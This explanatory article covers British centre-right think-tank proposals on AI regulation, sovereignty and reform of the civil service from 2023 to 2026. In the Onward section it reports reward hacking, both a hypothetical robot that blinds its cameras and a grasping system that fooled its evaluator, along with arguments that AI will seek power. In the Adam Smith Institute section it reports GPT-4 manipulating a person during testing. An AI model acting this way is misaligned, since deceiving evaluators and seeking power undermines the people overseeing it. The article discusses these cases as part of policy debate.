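# Policy Exchange and other centre-right British think tanks on AI

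## The five think tanks and the British debate on AI rules

Policy Exchange, Onward, the Centre for Policy Studies, the Adam Smith Institute and the Institute of Economic Affairs are centre-right British think tanks, private bodies that write policy papers to influence ministers, officials and journalists. All five have published on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of their best-known work on AI dates from 2023, when the government was deciding how to respond to systems like ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022.

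The five think tanks disagree about what the state should do. Some of their authors want a public body to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Others want ministers to hold off until someone can identify an actual harm. A third group focuses on how Whitehall is organised, or on sovereign capability, meaning AI models, computing power or skills that a country controls and need not obtain from foreign firms.

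### Who they are

The Institute of Economic Affairs is the oldest of the five. The businessman Antony Fisher founded it in 1955 to argue for free markets when both main parties accepted a large role for the state, and its pamphlets later influenced Margaret Thatcher's circle. Because it is a registered charity, it cannot back a party, though Liz Truss, the Conservative prime minister for 49 days in 2022, was close to it.

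Thatcher and Keith Joseph founded the Centre for Policy Studies in 1974, the year before she became Conservative leader. It remains the most plainly Thatcherite of the five, and its director, Robert Colvile, helped write the party's 2019 manifesto. The Adam Smith Institute, founded in 1977, became known for promoting privatisation. It also supports free markets, but is more libertarian and has looser ties to the party.

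Conservative modernisers founded Policy Exchange in 2002, and Michael Gove, later a cabinet minister, was its first chairman. It has since become the most security-minded of the five, and its work on AI includes a proposal for an Office for Superintelligence. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set British AI policy in 2023, worked there before he entered Parliament. Onward, founded in 2018, is the youngest of the five and the closest to the One Nation tradition, whose followers accept an active state as a way of holding the country together. Will Tanner, one of its founders, later worked for Sunak in Downing Street.

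All five think tanks depend on private money. British law does not generally require think tanks to name their donors, so what the public learns about their funding depends on what each one discloses and whether individual papers name a sponsor. The funding is worth checking when they write about AI, because technology firms have a stake in whether Parliament regulates them.

A think-tank paper usually gives its authors' view, and the institution may not hold one. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank outside the five, states beneath a guest commentary by Browne (2026), the former Labour defence secretary, that the opinions are his alone. The same caution applies to the five. The Adam Smith Institute, for example, has published a paper in favour of overseeing the most powerful models as well as work in favour of leaving them alone, so it is risky to attribute a view on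 AI to the institute itself.

### Light touch, safety and security

Three positions recur in the British debate. One is *light-touch regulation*, which means leaving AI to existing laws and sector regulators and adding rules only when a specific harm appears. For example, the financial regulator that already oversees a bank would also oversee its lending software, and nobody would regulate AI as such.

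The *safety-focused position* is the view that powerful AI systems may themselves behave dangerously or enable catastrophe, so their developers need outside checks. Much of the worry concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The *security-focused position* is the view that AI matters mainly for its effects on national power, defence and dependence on foreign suppliers.

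Light touch is a method of governing, while safety and security are worries about what might go wrong, so a politician can combine them. Sunak combined light touch with safety in 2023, when he set up a state body to test frontier models and declined to legislate. Browne combines safety with security by calling for a ban on uncontrollable AI, arguing that it would strip every state of its sovereignty.

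The Labour government has combined a focus on security with light regulation. DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026) summarises an April 2026 speech in which Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, presented AI as a matter of national security. Two months earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that the government would rely mainly on existing regulation and legislate "where necessary", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

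### From the white paper to Labour's promise

Sunak's government set out its approach to AI in a March 2023 white paper, a formal statement of policy. Existing regulators would govern the uses of AI, and the government would not regulate the underlying technology. Ministers thought it premature to make rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, because rules might stifle innovation and slow adoption. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this approach back through Boris Johnson's government to the years just after the Brexit vote, when diverging from the European Union became possible and then attractive.

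Critics soon objected that a sector regulator deals with an AI system only when somebody uses it in that sector, so no regulator oversees dangers that arise earlier, while a company trains the model. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones made this complaint in 2023, and the Conservative MP Damian Collins wanted companies to have to show that their systems were safe. Ritchie and colleagues also give a practical reason to regulate developers, who can change the training data or teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a hospital or bank that buys the finished product can do neither.

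They also take seriously the best argument on the other side, which is that Britain is a small market, so some companies may leave and withdraw their products if it imposes demands they do not already meet elsewhere. The European Union, by contrast, is large enough to make firms adapt. They therefore propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced models, with requirements close to what developers have already promised internationally. That would make it easier for companies to stay. It would also mean that, at least at first, British law added little to those promises beyond the power to enforce them.

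Sunak's position shifted towards safety during 2023. That spring he announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, originally meant largely to build sovereign capability and encourage adoption. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at the end of that month all three endorsed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the summer the taskforce had a new leader, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and a new emphasis on safety.

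In November 2023 Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among the 29 signatories of its declaration, which recognised particular risks from frontier models in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the same time the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, which was to test frontier models so that sudden advances would not surprise the country. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak had said the institute was needed because only the companies were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". But he said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the institute needed companies' consent to access their models.

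Rishi Sunak's government made another small concession in February 2024, when it accepted, without setting a date, that every country would eventually want some mandatory requirements on the most capable systems. Two months before the July election, the main developers made voluntary safety commitments at a second summit, held in Seoul.

The manifestos then differed on this point. Labour promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Both parties promised to ban sexual deepfakes, but the Conservatives proposed no law like Labour's for frontier developers, as the law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* The Conservatives instead promised funding, including more than £1.5 billion for large clusters of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, according to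 the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Labour won and repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, the annual statement of planned laws, but no frontier bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one likely reason was fear of losing overseas investment, especially from American companies. Peter Kyle had demanded binding rules in opposition, but as technology secretary he soon spoke of the "humility" and "statecraft" that ministers needed when dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would test AI long before it regulated. Soon afterwards the government renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. Its basic aims stayed the same, and the new name suited Washington, where "AI safety" had become an unpopular phrase.

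By the end of that year, some on Labour's own side were growing impatient. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted the manifesto promise to the government and blamed competing priorities for the delay. The following month, a peer complained in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy rules without knowing what those rules would be. A promise to regulate that never becomes a bill is awkward for both sides, because businesses still face uncertainty about the rules while the public gets no protection from them.

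Sunak had become more opposed to legislation. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told Olson (2025) in November 2025 for *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*. He said companies such as OpenAI were working well with the London researchers who tested their models. That cooperation counts in favour of the institute he founded, but it is an argument against legislation only while the companies keep volunteering.

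### The proposed ban and Burnham's warning

Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) correctly described Andy Burnham as his likely successor. On 8 September, when Burnham was prime minister, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that went far beyond the manifesto. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

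Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counts 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. The signatories ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement.

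ControlAI, the campaign group that published the letter, has drafted a *UK ASI Security Bill* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), which shows how far a ban might have to reach. A law against superintelligence alone would apply only once somebody was about to build it, so ControlAI also wants the state to monitor and restrict "precursors", and to prohibit them where appropriate. Much of the practical difficulty is in defining "precursors" broadly enough to include systems that could lead to superintelligence without also covering ordinary frontier models.

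The government refused to support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures against national-security risks, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Some peers were already asking for one such measure, emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026), Kelly reported both this safety concern and the security argument that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

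Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted a middle way between what he called "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). He also argued against a bill on the grounds that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or license. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue them, but that is far from a criminal prohibition, and copyright law does not address whether a model is dangerous.

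Burnham's language became much more urgent on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. He had just received a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, which Self (2026) quotes at some length in *Burnham*. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them.

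The institute warned in its letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once the acceleration was already under way. This is a problem for light-touch regulation. Waiting for a specific harm before regulating works when the harm comes in stages, because Parliament can respond to the first stage before the worst arrives. If the institute is right, the harm from a sharp acceleration may not come in stages. The letter is a judgement under uncertainty, and a defender of light-touch regulation can fairly answer that ministers could use the same reasoning to justify almost any precaution.

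Burnham's response was mostly international. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, set out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to agree on: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. He hopes to put them into a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency. At home he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered companies independent evaluation by the institute. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. The bill covers defence against attacks, and Labour has still not written its binding rules for frontier developers.

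A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he did not favour a British law because it could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). This is the small-market argument with higher stakes, since ministers used to fear losing investment and now fear losing access to the technology. Security-minded critics could reply that a country afraid to regulate its suppliers is too dependent on them.

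The Conservatives, in opposition since 2024, have largely kept to a light-touch approach. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, said in July 2026 that overregulation might stop AI companies from coming to Britain. Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*, reports that she put more weight on cheaper industrial energy and better conditions for business than on government strategy. "The cat's out of the bag," Badenoch said of AI. "We can't control it." Her speech came before Burnham's warning, and she does not speak for everyone in her party, as some Conservatives signed the September letter. Reform UK's position on frontier legislation is unclear and can't be reliably inferred from its general dislike of regulation.

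## Policy Exchange: reorganising the state and protecting national security

The cabinet committee that Burnham announced in November 2026 is the sort of change Policy Exchange has wanted since June 2025, when it published its main work on AI, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*. In it, Ed de Minckwitz (2025) argued that Britain's political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures did not fit the speed, scale and scope of technological change. He warned that without reform the country would fall behind economically and geopolitically. De Minckwitz had worked in government as a special adviser to David Cameron and Theresa May, and later as chief of staff to Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister. William Hague, a former Conservative leader and foreign secretary, wrote the foreword.

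### Why Whitehall is slow

De Minckwitz's case against Whitehall is mostly about incentives. His spring 2025 article *Can AI do it better?*, which launched the project, described a civil service that responds to every new problem by hiring. Officials found it easier to justify running costs for extra staff than capital spending on new systems, and managers' promotion depended on how many people worked for them. The civil service grew from 384,000 people in June 2016 to 514,000 in December 2024. He accepted that Brexit and Covid-19 explained much of the growth but did not think they excused the lack of reform.

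He wanted departments to connect their data, so that a health record could feed directly into a benefit decision and the education department could automatically identify children entitled to free school meals. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would do all but the most sensitive casework. Officials would be able to estimate the cost of a policy in minutes. He therefore thought a civil service of 250,000 could do far more in 2030 than one twice that size did in 2025.

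That means removing about 264,000 posts in five years, when the government was planning to cut 10,000 to 15,000. His main evidence was a study which found that existing AI tools could save more than eight million hours a year at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. That is roughly the working time of 5,000 full-time staff, or 2 per cent of the posts he wanted to remove. He expected the savings to multiply once departments joined up their systems, which is plausible, but they would have to grow about fiftyfold to match the cuts.

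Policy Exchange also tied the launch of the report to a new government trial of AI. The 20,000 officials in the trial used Microsoft's Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of their working time. A smaller evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, published later that year, found time savings on some tasks but no good evidence of higher productivity. Models have improved since, so both results probably understate what AI could do for government now.

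De Minckwitz expected critics to say that services might collapse, that the promises of AI were overblown or that adopting it would take more staff. He replied that they missed the point, because he was proposing a reinvention and they were thinking of incremental change. This reply is weak because the boldness of the plan does not address doubts about whether AI can replace half the civil service.

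The charge of slowness was fair in early 2024, when the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37 per cent of the public bodies surveyed had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. But according to Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026), British officials were amused to read in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to write laws with AI. Text from a language model was already in an act of Parliament, and the officials had decided not to publicise it. Parts of government could therefore move quickly without outsiders knowing, which is a reasonable argument for more scrutiny.

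### An office to advise and audit the government

City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* reports that the plan would create an Office for Superintelligence, modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that produces the official economic forecasts. The new office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well prepared the government was. Every department would have its own AI minister, who would together form a "superintelligence council" responsible for rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Senior officials would have to take AI training, and there would be separate programmes for people who wanted a career in advanced technology.

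The duties City AM describes for the Office for Superintelligence all concern the state's own readiness. City AM mentions no power to license developers, inspect their models or stop a release. The AI Security Institute already tested models with their developers' consent, and it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An Office with these duties would not change that arrangement.

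The name suggests a more dramatic remit, partly because de Minckwitz uses "superintelligence" loosely. In his spring article he defined artificial general intelligence as "models more capable than even the most expert humans in every cognitive endeavour", which is close to what most people in the debate mean by superintelligence. He expected governments to be using "superintelligent systems" within five to ten years to interpret large datasets, draft regulations, simulate policies and deal with the public. AI was already doing some of these office tasks in 2025.

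Neither the article nor Policy Exchange's summary of the report raises the possibility that people might lose control of such systems. De Minckwitz comes closest when listing "ethical oversight of algorithms" among the skills that officials will need. Browne, writing a year later, began with the danger. He recalled that before the first nuclear test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. The scientists who warn about superintelligence have not offered a similar reassurance.

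De Minckwitz worries that Britain will adopt AI too late, while Browne worries about what kind of AI it might adopt. Both could be right, but if Browne is, an office that checks whether departments are ready to use superintelligence should check the AI itself instead.

### Hague's earlier plan

Hague had earlier backed a plan that gave more attention to control. In June 2023 he and Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, published the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, which shares the 2025 diagnosis that Britain's institutions are not set up for technology that improves exponentially. They wanted a tenfold increase in the extra compute the government was planning, and a foundation models taskforce that reported to the prime minister.

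Blair and Hague also proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and become the "brain" of both a British regulator and an international one. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by members of the team, argues that controlling advanced AI is an unsolved research problem and will probably remain one, so regulators have to work unusually closely with researchers. Blair and Hague also hoped the laboratory would make Britain less reliant on Google DeepMind. According to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, they thought the Alan Turing Institute, the existing national centre for AI, had failed to keep the country at the cutting edge, and they wanted to wind down its functions.

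Five months later Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute, which took on much of the testing that Blair and Hague had in mind for Sentinel but had no regulator attached. Hague's 2025 foreword does not return to the lack of a regulator, at least in the passages that City AM quotes. He thought the argument that Britain must embrace AI had been won, and said the harder task was to reimagine the structures of government that must "oversee and be shaped by this change". The proposals that follow focus much more on how AI should reshape government than on oversight.

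### Would a watchdog without powers change anything?

The Office for Budget Responsibility is good evidence that a body can have influence without the power to give orders. It publishes forecasts and judges whether the chancellor is on course to meet fiscal rules that the chancellor chose, but it cannot set taxes or cut budgets. A bad verdict harms the government because the investors who lend to it also read the verdict. When Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without publishing a forecast from the office, borrowing costs jumped, and she resigned within weeks.

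An Office for Superintelligence would have neither of those advantages. There is no agreed measure of whether a department is ready for superintelligence, and no lender will charge the government more for being unready. Ministers could therefore ignore a critical audit.

Even the Office for Budget Responsibility needed some legal force, and since 2024 the law has required it to produce an assessment when a government announces very large tax or spending measures without requesting one. An AI watchdog would need at least the right to see departments' papers and to publish without permission. Parliament could also require ministers to respond to the watchdog's reports, as they must when the Climate Change Committee reports on progress in cutting emissions.

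Britain also already has an auditor, the National Audit Office, which was examining AI in government more than a year before de Minckwitz's report appeared. Departments have their own audit committees too. *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* (Gallagher, 2026), which advises those committees, notes that AI is becoming part of normal business while many organisations still depend on outdated systems. This supports de Minckwitz's complaint about capital spending, though it suggests that money for new systems would do more good than another auditor.

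The new Office could add expert guidance before departments commit themselves. But the design has a flaw, because a body that advises departments and then audits the results has a reason to conclude that its advice was good.

De Minckwitz criticises Whitehall for responding to each problem by creating more posts, and his proposal for new ministers is open to the same criticism. He could fairly reply that a few dozen jobs are trivial compared with the cuts he wants, and that the people in them would be there to push those cuts through. The law also allows no more than 95 ministers to sit in the Commons, so most departments would probably give the AI brief to a minister who already had another brief.

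That would save money but leave AI ministers with little time for AI. Even the single junior post that existed before July 2026 had several other responsibilities. *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, the official description of the job, lists AI regulation and the AI Security Institute alongside cybersecurity, digital identity and intellectual property.

British governments also rarely keep the same structure long enough to carry out long-term plans. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lasted from February 2023 to July 2026, too short a time to complete a five-year plan. A council drawn from every department might survive a reorganisation better, which is probably the best argument for having one.

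### What the government took up

Kanishka Narayan, then a Labour backbencher, endorsed the report, as did Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, and Dowden, de Minckwitz's former boss. Narayan had worked in the civil service, finance and technology, according to Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*. He became the junior AI minister in 2025.

On 20 July 2026 Burnham made him Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister and broke up the science and technology department. Four days later Burnham chose Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, to chair a new AI Taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister and took charge of the AI Security Institute. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) traces the design to the government's handling of Covid-19. Nothing suggests that Policy Exchange was responsible.

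The changes match the report's general aims better than its specific proposals. AI has one minister in cabinet, but not every department has an AI minister. Burnham's cabinet committee resembles the proposed superintelligence council. The government announced AI training for civil servants in June 2025, but this was general instruction in using the tools, not compulsory training for senior officials.

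No Office for Superintelligence exists. Burnham has in effect moved AI policy to the centre of government, as proposed, but left out the independent scrutiny. This is not surprising, since a taskforce that reports to the prime minister gives him more control, while a watchdog would mostly bring him bad press.

Narayan supports the report but has not treated it as a reason to legislate. Breese quotes him telling an audience at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". This is at least consistent with the report, because a minister can want to rebuild government around superintelligence without wanting a law for the companies that might create it.

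De Minckwitz has since become director of public policy at ServiceNow, which sells automation software to governments and businesses. In a November 2026 collection from the British Chambers of Commerce, for which Narayan wrote a foreword, he argues that government must transform its own systems and serve as a testing ground for AI. The chapter represents his own views, not those of Policy Exchange. His employer would benefit if ministers followed this advice, though he was already making a similar case in spring 2025.

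### Defence and national security

Much of Policy Exchange's security work is not about AI. In 2017 it published a paper by Sunak, then a backbench MP, on the danger of Russia cutting the undersea cables that carry Britain's internet traffic. In April 2026 it published *Defence and National Security: Fixing the Machine*, by three former senior defence officials (Howard, McKane and Woolley, 2026). Like de Minckwitz's report, it is about fixing the machinery of government, in this case for defence.

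Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal and senior fellow at Policy Exchange, appeared before the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2026 for its *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026). Policy Exchange has few specific proposals on record about military AI, intelligence or Chinese technology in supply chains, too few to credit it with a detailed security policy for AI.

AI was also a small part of Policy Exchange's output in the summer of 2026. It released eight publications between 1 July and 23 August, on subjects including tax, climate litigation and Iran. It presented one as being about AI, a 17 August paper on assessment and the value of a university degree.

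De Minckwitz argues that the countries that move fastest to put AI into their state machinery will gain an advantage in national power, and he points to Singapore, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates as governments already doing so. He does not address who supplies the AI. A civil service half its present size, with agents doing most of the casework, would struggle to pay benefits or process visas if a foreign company withdrew its models. Reynolds's fear of losing access to the newest models would then apply to basic public services. Linking health, tax, benefit and immigration records could also let a hostile intelligence service reach all of them through one breach.

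British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* accepts that there is "low-hanging fruit" in civil service adoption, but argues that Vallance's taskforce will have failed if it only gets Whitehall to use Claude, Anthropic's model, a little more. The think tank wants Britain to build enough leverage to decide its own course. De Minckwitz could answer that a badly run state has little leverage over anyone. But the more work Whitehall hands to foreign models, the more it needs a fallback. Some others on the centre right think this should be a state-backed British model.

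## Onward and an Adam Smith Institute paper: overseeing the most powerful models

Onward had suggested a British model two years before de Minckwitz's report came out. It published *The Generative AI Revolution* on 3 May 2023, nine days after the government announced its £100 million taskforce on foundation models. In the report, Shabbir Merali, a former Downing Street special adviser, and Ali Merali, then an economics doctoral student at Yale, urged ministers to fund "GB GPT", a large language model that, like the one behind ChatGPT, would learn from huge amounts of text. They also wanted a new regulator for the companies building the most advanced models.

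### GB GPT

The security argument starts from the risks of the state relying on a foreign company's system. The company could change the terms of access, or somebody else could tamper with the model. A cautious government might therefore keep AI out of public services altogether and lose the savings. Merali and Merali also thought that whoever builds a model chooses, often without saying so, which values it reflects.

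They wanted the government to pay most of the cost, supply data and commission a British firm, or a partnership of universities and companies, to build the model. In return, the government would own at least a majority stake and decide who could use the model. They did not want the state to compete with OpenAI, partly because it lacked the skill and partly because it would be joining an arms race. Job centres might use the model to suggest vacancies that suited a person's background, and the NHS might later use it to triage patients. A looser version of the plan would give grants to several smaller developers on conditions such as open access and British ownership.

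Merali and Merali estimated that the first model would cost £200 million to £400 million. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as a guide. It had cost more than $100 million, or about £80 million at the time. They assumed that a government starting from scratch would pay more, but gave no breakdown of the difference.

They called the estimate of £200 million to £400 million less than 0.3 per cent of annual government spending, which is true but far too cautious. Elsewhere in the report they put public sector receipts at £915 billion in 2021–22, and the estimate is only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of that. Spending was higher than receipts that year, so the estimate was an even smaller share of spending. They may have misplaced a decimal point, but the correction helps their case.

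The cost of a leading model has since risen sharply, as they expected. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. Developers rarely publish their costs, so there is no reliable figure for the newest models, but £400 million would almost certainly not pay for one. Matching an older model has become much cheaper. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for a model comparable to later versions of GPT-4 at under $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments.

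The Onward budget would therefore buy a model well behind the frontier, and probably no one would need it. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model, and a government can run a copy on its own servers, where no foreign company can withdraw it. The House of Lords Library lists greater use of open technologies among the alternatives to complete digital sovereignty. A downloaded model still comes with its maker's values and any hidden flaws, so using one addresses concerns about access better than concerns about tampering.

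The government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI scheme in April 2026, according to ITPro's *UK is in prime position to become a global leader in AI*. That is more than the top estimate for GB GPT, but the money is meant for a different purpose, supporting companies across the country. Liz Kendall said at the time that sovereignty was "not about isolationism" and that Britain would keep using the best technology available.

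Many doubt that full sovereignty is possible. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) predicts that only a handful of countries will have the capital, compute and power to lead in AI by the end of the decade. A British model would also run on chips that foreign companies design and make. Feeney's *Sovereignty by design* (2026), written for the think tank Re:State, therefore proposes security requirements that depend on how sensitive each system is. Under this approach, software that pays benefits might need a British fallback, while an office writing assistant would not.

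This seems a better use of limited money than a single national model, but ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a Cambridge policy brief, warns that British investment may lead to "managed dependence". A country can pay for data centres and research and still only rent access to somebody else's technology.

Copyright law was also an obstacle to GB GPT. Merali and Merali wanted to let companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, as the European Union does. Ministers had recently dropped a broader exception after protests from publishers and musicians, and the law has still not changed, so a state-backed developer would have faced the same risk of lawsuits as a private one.

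### From a cleaning robot to existential risk

British ownership would not make a model safe, and the report deals with alignment separately. Merali and Merali began with an imaginary robot that earns a reward when its office looks clean. It might switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess. Something similar had happened in an experiment at OpenAI, where a system meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

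Merali and Merali relied on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue from these small failures to a threat to humanity. The first is that a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goal is. The second is that some things, such as more compute or information, are useful for very different goals, much as money is useful to people with different ambitions. They concluded that a highly capable AI would probably seek power.

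That goes further than the premises allow. Bostrom's ideas show that an intelligent system could have harmful goals and that power would help it pursue them, but not how often companies' training methods will produce such a system. Merali and Merali themselves called both properties hypothetical, and they cited a survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an existential risk at 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance does not make disaster likely, but it is a larger risk than most people would accept on a flight.

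They then argued that precautions need not require much sacrifice. Calls to pause research or restrict chips imply that society must give up some of the benefits of AI to be safe. In their view this trade-off "disappears in practice", because developers can release models to billions of people only if those people have confidence in them.

Their own evidence suggests otherwise. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months without any public body certifying it, and they noted that office workers could start using it without waiting for a manager to decide. People trust what they can see working, but a model that writes good letters may have flaws that matter only once it is more capable or controls something important. The claim is more believable for hospitals, which have to justify the equipment they use.

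Elsewhere, Merali and Merali accepted that adoption could be too fast. They estimated that, if British jobs resembled American ones, AI might affect at least half the tasks of 6.3 million British workers. They therefore wanted the Treasury to prepare to shift taxes from labour to capital, partly to slow automation if jobs disappeared too quickly. The proposal is unusual for a centre-right think tank and hard to reconcile with the idea that safety and rapid adoption go together.

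### The Office for Foundational Models

Merali and Merali's first safety proposal was a national set of evaluations, or standard tests of how a model behaves. Developers train models to do well on such tests, so the pair reasoned that Britain could influence training everywhere by writing them. Ministers could also require a minimum score in critical areas such as healthcare.

But a model trained to pass a test may learn only to pass it, like the robot that fooled its evaluator. Keeping the test secret makes it a better check, but then developers cannot train towards it. Britain would probably need public tests to set standards and secret ones to check whether models met them.

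Developers and data-centre operators would also have to report how much compute they used, mostly from records they already kept. The main purpose was for the government to find out what safety researchers needed to keep up with the companies, then give them and other academics priority access to compute. In 2021 the leading laboratories had employed fewer than 100 people on alignment. Officials could also use the reports to notice when a company began training an unusually large model, though Merali and Merali gave this use little attention.

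The Office for Foundational Models, or OFFOM, would enforce the monitoring and set rules for developing, using and deploying general-purpose models. Sector regulators would still oversee particular uses. Merali and Merali thought this division would not work without a central regulator, since one chatbot can write adverts, draft contracts and give medical advice. OFFOM would regulate the companies that make AI, while Policy Exchange's later Office for Superintelligence was meant to check the government's readiness.

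The report is vague about what OFFOM could do to a company that broke the rules. OFFOM could presumably demand information, because compulsory reporting would mean little otherwise, but Merali and Merali did not specify powers to license developers, fine them or block a release. Without those powers, OFFOM could respond to a dangerous model only by publishing a warning, which the company could ignore.

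They expected clear rules to attract AI companies by reducing legal uncertainty. Reynolds now fears that a British law would drive the newest models away. Both may be right about different laws, since a company can hand over training records at little cost but could lose a great deal from a veto over its main product.

### A free-market argument for audits

The Adam Smith Institute is a less obvious source of proposals for overseeing technology companies. In September 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, it published *Tipping Point*, a discussion paper by Axiotes and Bolland. *Tipping Point* called for compulsory outside audits of the largest and riskiest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models.

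Before training began, a developer would tell a monitoring body how much compute it planned to use and what it expected the model could do. The developer would report alarming test results during training and continue testing after release. Outside auditors would have full access to the model and its training data, and would make any harms or failures public.

Axiotes and Bolland pointed to a precedent in which OpenAI voluntarily let ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, examine GPT-4. The testers got the model to manipulate a person into doing a task for it, but they had an older version of the model and lacked some of the data they needed. When access is voluntary, the company can decide how much the testers see.

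The paper sets no threshold for a large or risky training run and does not specify what would happen if a model failed. Axiotes and Bolland cited a proposal to require advance approval for the riskiest runs, which would amount to a licence and go much further than an audit.

They reconciled all this with free-market principles by keeping the exception narrow. They believed new technology is usually good and estimated that nearly 99 per cent of AI models are harmless. They criticised the European Union's AI Act because compliance might cost a small firm using a high-risk system up to €400,000. But they argued that existential risk was different because everyone benefits when somebody reduces it, including those who paid nothing. Markets therefore provide too little protection, just as they provide too few street lamps. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down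 for safety may fall behind one that does not.

This is ordinary economics, and it is more convincing than Onward's claim that the trade-off disappears. It explains why a company that sincerely wants to be safe might still cut corners, and why its rivals might welcome a rule that binds them all. A free-market critic can accept the theory and still ask whether the risk is real enough to justify the rule, because the theory cannot show whether it is.

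It does imply that one country acting alone will achieve little. Axiotes and Bolland wanted Britain to lead in creating an International Agency for AI, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect systems and enforce audits in member countries. They thought it had to include rivals, as nuclear verification had included Russia. Models are much easier to copy and hide than uranium, which is one reason to monitor the large data centres where companies train them.

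Axiotes and Bolland's most original proposal for Britain was "regulatory markets", an idea they took from Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The government would define the results it wanted, and private regulators would compete to design the rules and checks. Officials would accredit the best regulators and supervise their work. Axiotes and Bolland hoped this would bring in money and expertise that the civil service could not attract.

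Much would depend on who paid the private regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose products they rated, and gave top ratings to many products that later failed. AI developers would have a similar reason to prefer a lenient regulator. The government could withdraw such a regulator's accreditation, but officials would first have to recognise that its checks were poor, and the proposal assumes that they lack the expertise. The proposal might work for something easy to measure, such as how quickly companies report incidents, but alignment is much harder to measure.

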